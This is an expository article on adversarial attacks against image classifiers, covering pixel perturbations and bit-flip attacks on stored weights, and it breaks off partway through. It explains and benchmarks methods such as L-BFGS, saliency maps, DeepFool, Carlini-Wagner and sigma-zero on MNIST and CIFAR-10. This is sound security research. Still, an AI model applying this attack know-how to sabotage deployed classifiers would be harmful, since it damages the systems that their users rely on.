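# Adversarial Examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a Baseline for Attacks on Model Weights

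## Two ways to attack an image classifier, and the units used to measure them

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label, such as "7" or "frog", from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of multiplications and additions. The label depends on both the picture and the network's parameters, a large set of stored numbers tuned during training. An attacker can try to cause a wrong label by changing either the picture or the parameters.

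An *input attack* changes the image and leaves the network as it is. It produces an *adversarial example*, an image deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. A *parameter attack* changes the stored parameters of a trained network without interfering with its training. Christian Szegedy and colleagues pointed out adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have measured them since, very often on two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Parameter attacks are a newer subject, and researchers often use the older measurements as a baseline for them. The comparison is difficult because researchers count different things for each kind of attack.

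### The classifier and the two datasets

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write a classifier as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the list of pixel values and $\theta$ the list of parameters. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe each layer as multiplying its inputs by a matrix of weights, adding numbers called biases, and applying a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last step turns the resulting scores into one probability per class, and the class with the largest probability is the label. Carlini and Wagner introduce $\theta$ but then drop it from their notation because the network never changes in their work.

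MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so $x$ has 784 values. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so $x$ has 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classes are of equal size, so a network that gives every image the same label scores 10%, the *chance accuracy*.

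MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, yet most empirical studies of robustness still rely on datasets like them, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks built to resist input attacks, *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 118 entries for CIFAR-10, under two different budgets, and 30 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The computation required probably explains most of this. A serious attack runs the network forwards and backwards a hundred times or more for each image, which means at least a million passes over the CIFAR-10 test set, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Habit also plays a part, because researchers need to compare new results with old ones.

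### Two optimisation problems

Both attacks start from the *loss*, written $L$: a number that is small when the network gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and large when it does not. Training pushes the loss down. An untargeted input attack pushes it up for one image by adding a change $\delta$ to the pixels:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{with } \delta \text{ no larger than } \varepsilon .$$

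The limit $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. A parameter attack pushes the loss up over many images at once by adding a change $\Delta$ to the parameters:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i;\theta+\Delta),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{with } \Delta \text{ no larger than } B .$$

Researchers measure $B$ in different ways. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, cap the number of stored bits the attacker may change. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, cap the largest change to any one weight, as one might for a pixel. They also let the attacker change the image and the weights together.

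Input attacks and parameter attacks take the maximum and the average in opposite orders. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines robustness to input attacks through the worst loss within the budget, averaged over images. This is an average of maxima, so with 10,000 test images the attacker gets 10,000 separate changes, each fitted to its image. A parameter attack is the maximum of an average, since the same $\Delta$ applies to every image. But the parameter attacker only has to make the change once and doesn't need to alter any image that a user submits.

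Most attackers with access to the network use gradients to find a good $\delta$ or $\Delta$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is a list of slopes, one per pixel value. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly while everything else stayed fixed. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ has one slope per parameter instead. Training uses this second gradient to change the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and a parameter attacker uses it to change them in the opposite direction. An input attacker uses the gradient with respect to $x$ to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

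Suppose the network were a single weighted sum, $s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, with a high $s$ favouring some wrong class. The slope of $s$ with respect to pixel $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$. If the attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, $s$ rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so hundreds of changes too small to see can together raise $s$ a lot. The slope with respect to weight $w_i$ is the pixel value $x_i$. Where the image is black, $x_i$ is zero, and changing that weight has no effect on $s$ for this image, though it may have a large effect for another. This is why a parameter attacker wants a batch of images (Rakin and colleagues use 128 for CIFAR-10).

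The parallel holds less closely for the defender. Against input attacks, the defender adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss while the attacker adjusts $\delta$ to raise it. Against parameter attacks, as *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) notes, both adjust $\theta$.

### How large a change is

"No larger than $\varepsilon$" means nothing until someone says how to measure size. Three measures, all called norms, dominate the work on images:

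- The L0 norm is the number of values changed, by whatever amount.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: square the change to each value, add the squares up, take the root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Every value may move that far.

Even the way L0 is counted varies slightly. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so changing all three colour values of one CIFAR-10 pixel counts as one change, rather than the three you would get by counting values.

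Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most papers divide by 255 and work on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second, and papers often write it as 8/255 to make the scale clear. If all $n$ values in an image move by the same amount $\varepsilon$, the L2 length of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Since $\sqrt{n}$ is 28 for MNIST ($n = 784$) and about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 ($n = 3{,}072$), we get the following equivalents for two customary L-infinity budgets and for the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

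| Budget | Change per value, 0-to-1 scale | Same change, 0-to-255 scale | L2 length if every value moves that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5, spread evenly | 0.009 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The MNIST budget looks very large next to the others, since it lets the attacker move every pixel nearly a third of the way from black to white. Changing every pixel by that much gives an L2 distance of 8.4. Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is under 9, so the budget is nearly enough to turn one digit into another. But if the attacker adds speckle all over the image instead, the strokes mostly stay in place and people can often still read the digit. On CIFAR-10, noise of only 0.2 per value makes most images unrecognisable.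 A budget of 0.5 makes the test meaningless on any dataset, because the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey.

The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to four sizes, trained separate classifiers at each, and found that larger images needed less distortion to fool them. They measured distortion as mean squared error, which is the squared L2 length divided by the number of values in the image. For one of their undefended classifiers of vegetable seeds, the error that sufficed to fool it on 90% of the images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, while the number of values grew 39-fold. The L2 length of the change the attacker needed, however, rose from about 0.15 to about 0.29.

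### What the attacker wants and can see

A *targeted* attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, while an *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label. With ten classes there are nine possible targets, and some are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target, the hardest and a random one. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) applies the same distinction to attackers who modify the network itself. An untargeted attack on the network's parameters usually aims to severely reduce its overall accuracy.

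In a *white-box* attack, the attacker can read the weights and so compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees at most the network's outputs. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) divides access more finely, by whether the attacker knows the parameters, knows only the network's design, or can send the network images and get back either the full scores or only the label.

All these grades describe what an attacker can read. A parameter attack also requires write access to the memory that holds the weights, which an input attack does not need. An attacker can have write access without read access. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) compares an attacker who changes weights without being able to read them with others who read both the weights and test data. Carlini and colleagues consider an attacker who can flip bits in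 the weights to be outside the scope of a defence against adversarial examples.

### Three percentages for one experiment

Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its *clean accuracy* is 90%. An attacker then alters every image within some budget, and the network still labels 450 correctly, so its *robust accuracy* is 45%. The error under attack is 55%, but the network had already mislabeled 100 of those 550 images before the attack. The attacker turned 450 of the 900 correct answers into wrong ones, which is an *attack success rate* of 50%.

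Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the success rate this way, counting only images that were classified correctly before the attack. They relate it to the two accuracies with the formula: robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate), which is 0.45 = 0.90 × 0.50 for the invented network. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also divides by the number of correctly classified images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all the test images, which would give the invented network a success rate of 45%, or 55% if images misclassified before the attack also count as successes.

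The choice of denominator can change which network looks more robust. A second network with 60% clean accuracy and the same 45% robust accuracy yields an attack success rate of only 25%. It seems twice as hard to attack as the first because it misclassifies more clean images, which are excluded from the success rate.

A percentage can also mislead if the attack has no budget or is too weak. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can replace the picture with a picture of something else, and should succeed every time. Some researchers therefore report the median size of the smallest change that works, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) regards as incompatible with a success rate at a fixed budget. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, since a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of the surviving 450.

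A parameter attack has no natural per-image success rate. It produces one altered network with a single accuracy over the whole test set, and the attack is usually measured by the number of bits flipped to reach that accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues count the flips needed to push accuracy below 11%. The two kinds of attack also have different accuracy floors. An input attacker can drive robust accuracy to zero by finding a separate wrong label for each image, while a network so damaged that it labels every image "frog" still scores 10%, because a tenth of the test images are frogs.

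### Bits, and why some matter more

A computer stores each weight as a sequence of bits, and a *bit flip* changes one of them from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Attackers have flipped bits in real memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory until charge leaks across. The harm one flip can do depends on the number format.

Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point weights. That format uses eight bits for the exponent, and flipping the highest one turns a weight of 0.3 into about $10^{38}$. Rakin and colleagues found in simulation that one such flip, in a weight picked at random, could disable an ImageNet classifier, so the attack doesn't require a clever search.

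Many deployed networks are *quantised*, meaning that they store their weights as low-precision whole numbers, typically with 8 bits, to save memory and time. In the usual scheme, the largest weight in a layer becomes 127, every other weight becomes the nearest whole number on the same scale, and the network multiplies by the step size when it computes. The eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from highest to lowest. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weight stored as 85, or 01010101. Flipping the highest bit subtracts 128, giving −43, while flipping only the lowest gives 84. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, the original weight is 0.335, and these flips change it to −0.169 and 0.331 respectively.

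So a single flip can move a weight by at most about the size of the largest weight in its layer. Most flips do far less damage, and flipping 100 random bits in a quantised version of the ImageNet classifier lowered its accuracy by 0.6%. An attacker on a quantised network therefore has to choose which bits to flip, and gradients help with that as well. The slope of the loss with respect to a bit is the slope with respect to its weight, times the step size, times the bit's place value, so the highest bit of a weight always has a slope 128 times as steep as the lowest. Even a bit with a steep slope may be useless to the attacker, because it can only flip to its other value. If the bit is already 1 and the loss rises towards 1, flipping it to 0 would lower the loss.

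Pixel values are stored as bytes, as are the weights of an 8-bit quantised network, so the two attacks can be roughly compared. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8, the value of its fourth-lowest bit. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. An attacker who targets the weights of a quantised network can flip only a handful of bits, and so has good reason to choose the bits with the highest value.

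## Experiments that search for the smallest change to an image

The earliest experiments on adversarial examples set no perturbation budget. For each image, the attacker looks for the nearest input that the network labels wrongly, and the experimenter reports the average distance. If $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that } f(x+\delta;\theta)=t \text{ and every value of } x+\delta \text{ lies between 0 and 1.}$$

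In the untargeted version, any label except the correct one will do.

An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should succeed on practically every image, since they could paint a new digit over the old one. If the success rate is well below 100%, the attack is probably faulty. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks and used the success rate without a limit to check that each one was working. The main result of such an experiment is the distance between the original image and the altered one. Rakin and colleagues' count of bit flips is likewise a measure of effort rather than a success rate.

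The condition on the label makes the problem hard to solve directly, because a label either changes or it doesn't, which leaves an optimiser no gradient to follow. Attacks of this kind differ mostly in what they use in place of that condition.

### The first search, and a control with random noise

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, replaced the condition with the loss for the target label:

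$$\min_{\delta}\;c\,\|\delta\|_2+L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,t\big).$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the objective penalises distance from the original image. If it is too high, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the label changes but the image changes more than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of $c$ and keeps the successful image closest to the original. For each value, Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the curvature of a function from its last few gradients and keeps every pixel within the allowed range. The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single bottom), but a neural network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation.

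The experiments covered six MNIST models. Three were linear classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were small networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, which map their input to a value between 0 and 1. The last was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For every model, the image changes reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%.

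| Model | Test error before the attack | Average distortion per pixel | Same distortion as L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| Sigmoid, 100 units per hidden layer | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| Sigmoid, 200 units per hidden layer | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
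| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

Szegedy and colleagues reported the distortion as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared change over the 784 pixels. Multiplying by $\sqrt{784}=28$ gives the L2 length in the last column. The model that needed the largest change was also the least accurate, misclassifying a fifth of the unmodified test digits, so a large distance does not prove that a classifier is good.

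As a control, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, independent random numbers from a bell curve, to the same images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 distorted the images more than the attack needed to on either sigmoid network, but neither network made any errors. With a standard deviation of 0.3, an L2 length of about 8.4, their error rates were 5% and 4.3%. The linear classifiers' error rates were 1 to 9 percentage points higher than on clean images. Even at a standard deviation of 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy in one test was 51%.

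These networks tolerated a random change more than four times as long as the adversarial change that fooled them on every image, so the direction of the change matters far more than its length. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They also found that some of the altered images fooled networks other than the one they had attacked.

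### Changing as few pixels as possible

An attacker can also try to change as few pixels as possible, regardless of how much each one changes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) did this in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* using a *saliency map*, which scores how useful each pixel is to the attacker. Their attack on an MNIST digit goes as follows.

1. Compute the slope of each of the ten class scores with respect to each of the 784 pixels. Papernot and colleagues used the raw scores, called *logits*, that the network computes just before it turns them into probabilities.
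2. For each pair of pixels, add up the two slopes of the target class's score, and call the sum $\alpha$. Add up the slopes of all the other classes' scores, and call that sum $\beta$.
3. Keep only the pairs where $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta$ is negative, so that brightening both pixels helps the target and hurts its rivals. Choose the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$.
4. Turn both pixels fully white and remove them from the search.
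5. Repeat until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its cap on the number of pixels.

The attack considers pairs because very few single pixels pass the test in step 3. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with slopes of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the rest, and another with slopes of −0.5 and −6. Each fails alone, the first because it also raises the other classes' outputs slightly and the second because it lowers the target's output. Together they have $\alpha=4.5$ and $\beta=-5.9$, which makes them an excellent choice for the attack. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs to score at every step, and this number grows with the square of the number of pixels.

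Papernot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. They used 30,000 digits and tried all nine wrong labels for each, making 270,000 attempts. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 pixels over 56 steps. The attack reached the chosen label in 97.10% of attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784. A version that turned pixels black instead of white reached the chosen label in 64.7% of attempts.

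Only 32 pixels change, but each may go all the way from black to white, so the L2 length of the change can be as much as $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$, about three times what Szegedy and colleagues needed for their sigmoid networks. These changes are visible as bright speckles, so Papernot and colleagues checked whether people could still read the digits. Participants in an online study correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and 90% of altered ones when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels. Beyond that, the figure fell to 71%. The cap on the attack is therefore close to the point where digits start to become ambiguous.

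### DeepFool and the distance to a straight boundary

There is one kind of classifier for which the smallest change has an exact formula. Take a linear classifier with two classes, which computes $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and chooses the class by the sign. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface where $g(x)=0$. A change $\delta$ alters $g$ by $w\cdot\delta$, and for a given L2 length this is largest when $\delta$ points along $w$, where it equals $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$. To cancel a score of $g(x)$, the attacker therefore needs

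$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \delta=-\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

For an image of two pixels with $w=(3,4)$ and a score of 1, the smallest change is $(-0.12,-0.16)$. It lowers the score by $0.36+0.64=1$ and has length 0.2, which is 1 divided by 5. Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker would move both pixels by the same amount, 1 divided by the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.14.

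*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends this to neural networks with more than two classes. A linear classifier with several classes has a boundary between the current label and each of the others. The attacker computes the distance to each boundary, which is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, and moves the image to the closest one. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool replaces each score with its tangent at the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats from there. It stops when the label changes, usually in fewer than three rounds. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, the attacker finally increases the total change by 2% to cross it.

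Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the L-BFGS search on four small networks. They divided the L2 length of each change by the L2 length of the image, so a value of 0.20 means the change's L2 length was a fifth of the image's. Their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Network | DeepFool, change relative to image | L-BFGS search, change relative to image | Time per image, DeepFool | Time per image, L-BFGS |
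|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.11 s | over 4 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 s | over 2 s |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.023 | 0.024 | 1.1 s | over 50 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.22 s | over 7 s |

The distances are only a little shorter, but DeepFool is more than 30 times as fast. With the L-infinity version, the average change was 10% and 4% of the brightest pixel value on the two MNIST networks, and 0.8% and 1.5% on the two CIFAR-10 networks. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, because at each step it moves toward whichever boundary looks closest. It is also untargeted, so it doesn't measure the change needed to reach harder labels.

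### Carlini and Wagner's three attacks

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues and asked which version of it works best. They compared seven objective functions and three ways of keeping the pixels in range, and used the winners to defeat a defence called defensive distillation. Their L2 attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot h(x+\delta),\qquad h(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big),$$

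where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. While some other class is ahead of the target, $h$ is the size of its lead. With $\kappa=0$, the setting for their main results, $h$ drops to zero as soon as the target draws level, and the optimiser can then concentrate on distance. A larger $\kappa$ makes it continue until the target leads by that margin.

Using logits helps because probabilities are nearly flat far from a boundary. If the network gives the target a probability of one in a million, a small change to a pixel makes no noticeable difference. For one objective based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. The constant $c$ must be enormous for the search to make progress at first, but near the boundary the same $c$ is about a million times too large, so distance has almost no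 influence on the optimiser. The target's logit, by contrast, rises almost in a straight line between the two images, so one value of $c$ works throughout the search. The worst objective was the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which earlier work had recommended most often. It gave distances about three times those of the best objective.

Keeping pixels between 0 and 1 causes trouble of its own. If the attacker simply cuts off values outside the range, the slope there is zero, and a pixel that has overshot may never come back. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by a change of variables,

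$$x_i+\delta_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big),$$

and let the optimiser choose $w_i$ freely. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, every $w_i$ gives a legal pixel. For the best objectives, this made much less difference than the choice of objective did.

To set $c$, they look for the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. In an experiment on MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave longer distances. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best. This search takes a lot of computation: when comparing objectives, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. They then rounded each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255 and repaired any damage to the attack by adjusting single pixels, so their results are for images that can be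 saved to a file. Most earlier work had skipped the rounding, which matters little when every pixel changes by 10% but a good deal when the changes are tiny.

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of changed pixels because that count has no useful gradient. The L0 attack instead runs the L2 attack repeatedly and eliminates pixels. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel contributed by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to that pixel. It then restores the least useful pixel to its original value and freezes it. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. The saliency-map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding them, and it cannot undo a bad choice.

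The L-infinity norm is hard to minimise because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the norm penalises only the first, so the optimiser can keep alternating between the two, shrinking one while the other grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack brings all the changes below it.

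### What the Carlini and Wagner attacks found

Carlini and Wagner tested the first 1,000 test images of each dataset on undefended networks, which had a clean accuracy of 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. They reimplemented DeepFool and ran a public implementation of the saliency-map attack for comparison.

| Attack and unit | MNIST, easiest label | MNIST, random label | MNIST, hardest label | CIFAR-10, easiest label | CIFAR-10, random label | CIFAR-10, hardest label |
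|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| Saliency map on logits, L0 | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

All of these attacks succeeded on 100% of the images, except for the saliency map with the hardest MNIST label, which succeeded on 98%.

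In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the saliency-map attack needed to change 56 pixels to reach a random target label on MNIST, compared with 32 in the experiments by Papernot and colleagues. Papernot and colleagues counted an attempt that reached 112 pixels as a failure and left it out of their average, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted every success, however many pixels it took. The networks also differ, but the 112-pixel cap probably accounts for part of the gap.

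CIFAR-10 images needed far smaller changes than MNIST digits. An L2 length of 0.33, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each value by about 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, while the 1.76 for MNIST changes each pixel by about 16 steps. Part of the difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network, which was much less accurate. It had already mislabelled some of the 1,000 photographs, and the easiest attack on those requires no change. If a fifth of the photographs needed no change, the average of 0.17 for the easiest attack would become about 0.21 for the rest.

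The usual L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10 are larger than an attacker typically needs against an undefended network. Even for the hardest label, the average distance was 0.23 on MNIST and 0.019 on CIFAR-10.

The strength of an attack can affect what people conclude from it. Papernot and colleagues started from a completely black image and used their attack to add pixels until the network classified the image as a given digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, a person could recognise the digit in the result, which suggested that the network had learned something about its shape. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attacks, none of the digits were recognisable, so the network apparently did not need that much of the shape to classify an image as a digit.

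### How later attacks shortened the distances

Every distance in these experiments is only an upper bound, like robust accuracy measured by an attack, because the attack may have missed a closer adversarial example. In Carlini and Wagner's results for the easiest CIFAR-10 label, for example, a simpler attack that takes repeated small steps reached an average L-infinity distance of about 0.008, less than the 0.0092 of their purpose-built method. Establishing a lower bound is much harder because it requires proving that no closer example exists.

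A loose bound can lead to a wrong conclusion about a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples and tracked its robustness with DeepFool and with a cruder one-step attack. The cruder attack overestimated the improvement and did not detect an initial drop in robustness.

The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues gives an idea of how far the older methods are from finding the smallest change. They ran every attack on five CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and four with defences, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they used the shortest distance found by any attack as the best available estimate of the true minimum. They scored each attack by how close it came to this estimate over the whole range of perturbation budgets. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best result on every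 image.

For L2, DDN and APGD shared the top score of 92.9%. APGD was designed for a fixed perturbation budget but can find minimum distances if the attacker searches over budgets. Two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%, among the lowest. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and the better implementation used only about a quarter of its 2,000 allowed passes, so it is quick but measures the minimum poorly. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack scored 62.5% and succeeded on only 86.2% of images, partly because 2,000 passes is a small fraction of what the original search uses. The top attacks mostly use the gradient's direction but not its size, and shorten their steps as they go. None reached 100%, so even the best attacks sometimes missed a closer example that another attack found.

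An attack's implementation matters almost as much as its algorithm. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the original implementation of APGD scored 90.9% and one popular library's version scored 26%. The library's version restarts the attack five times by default and runs out of passes before it can try smaller budgets.

For L0, the leader by a wide margin was σ-zero, with 98.4%. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation, in which a change of $\delta_i$ counts as

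$$\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+0.001}.$$

A value that hasn't moved counts as 0, one that has moved by 0.1 counts as 0.91, and one that has moved by 0.5 counts as 0.996. This count has a slope, so gradient descent can reduce it. The attack combines the count with the logit gap of Carlini and Wagner but needs no search over $c$. As soon as the network mislabels the image, the logit term vanishes and the optimiser reduces only the count. The term returns if the network labels the image correctly again. At each step the attack also resets to zero any change smaller than a threshold, which rises while the image is adversarial and falls while it isn't.

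On two MNIST networks trained to resist L2 and L-infinity attacks, σ-zero needed to change a median of 16 and 9 pixels. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist various attacks, the medians ranged from 11 to 32 of the 3,072 values in each image. It succeeded on every image for all six networks. On the MNIST network with the median of 9, the other L0 attacks tested had medians between 18 and 89. Judged by the weakest attack alone, that network would have seemed about ten times as robust as it did under σ-zero, whose median is itself only an upper bound on the true minimum.

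### The spread behind an average

Two networks with the same average distance can have very different robust accuracies at a given budget. Suppose fooling one network takes an L2 change of 2.0 on every image, while fooling another takes 0.1 on half of the images and 3.9 on the other half. Both have an average distance of 2.0, but an attacker with a budget of 1 can't fool the first network on any image and can fool the second on half of them.

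In experiments, the difficulty of an attack varies considerably with the original digit and the target label. Papernot and colleagues found that 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits and 0, 2 and 8 were hard, while 1 and 7 were the hardest labels to produce. In Carlini and Wagner's results on MNIST, the hardest label required changing almost four times as many pixels as the easiest. Their L2 attack made a visible change in only a few cases, including one where it turned a 7 into a 6.

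Average distances are harder to interpret when some attacks fail. Carlini and Wagner average only over successes, so an attack that fails on difficult images can have a misleadingly short average distance. The σ-zero experiments count a failure as an infinite distance and report the median, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. One older attack succeeded on only 14.7% of the images for a CIFAR-10 network, so its median was infinite.

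A curve of success rate against budget avoids most of these problems. A minimum-distance attack provides this curve without further runs, because each image's distance is the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on it. For the CIFAR-10 network with the median of 32 values, Cinà and colleagues report that 38.6% of attacks succeeded within 24 values and 73.0% within 50. For the remaining 27% of images, σ-zero found no adversarial example within 50 values.

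## Experiments that fix the size of the change in advance

In a second kind of experiment, the experimenter chooses the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ before the attack begins. The attacker then looks for the most damaging change to each test image within that budget, and the experimenter reports the robust accuracy. Robust accuracy gives less information about each image than a minimum distance does, since an image that fails at a tenth of the budget counts the same as one that fails only at the full budget. But the attack is simpler, because the attacker doesn't have to balance distance against success, and results from different laboratories can be compared if they use the same budget.

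A minimum-distance attack stops close to the boundary between two labels, where the network gives both labels similar probabilities. An attack with a fixed limit on the size of the change continues past the boundary to raise the loss further, so the network often gives the wrong label a very high probability.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Researchers had at first suspected the networks' extreme nonlinearity, but linear classifiers have adversarial examples too.

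Their argument starts from the precision of image files. A file with 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes of that size. A weighted sum $s=w\cdot x$ doesn't ignore them, because the attacker can move every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i),\qquad w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon m n,$$

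where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity size of the change is $\varepsilon$ however many values move, but its effect on the score grows with $n$.

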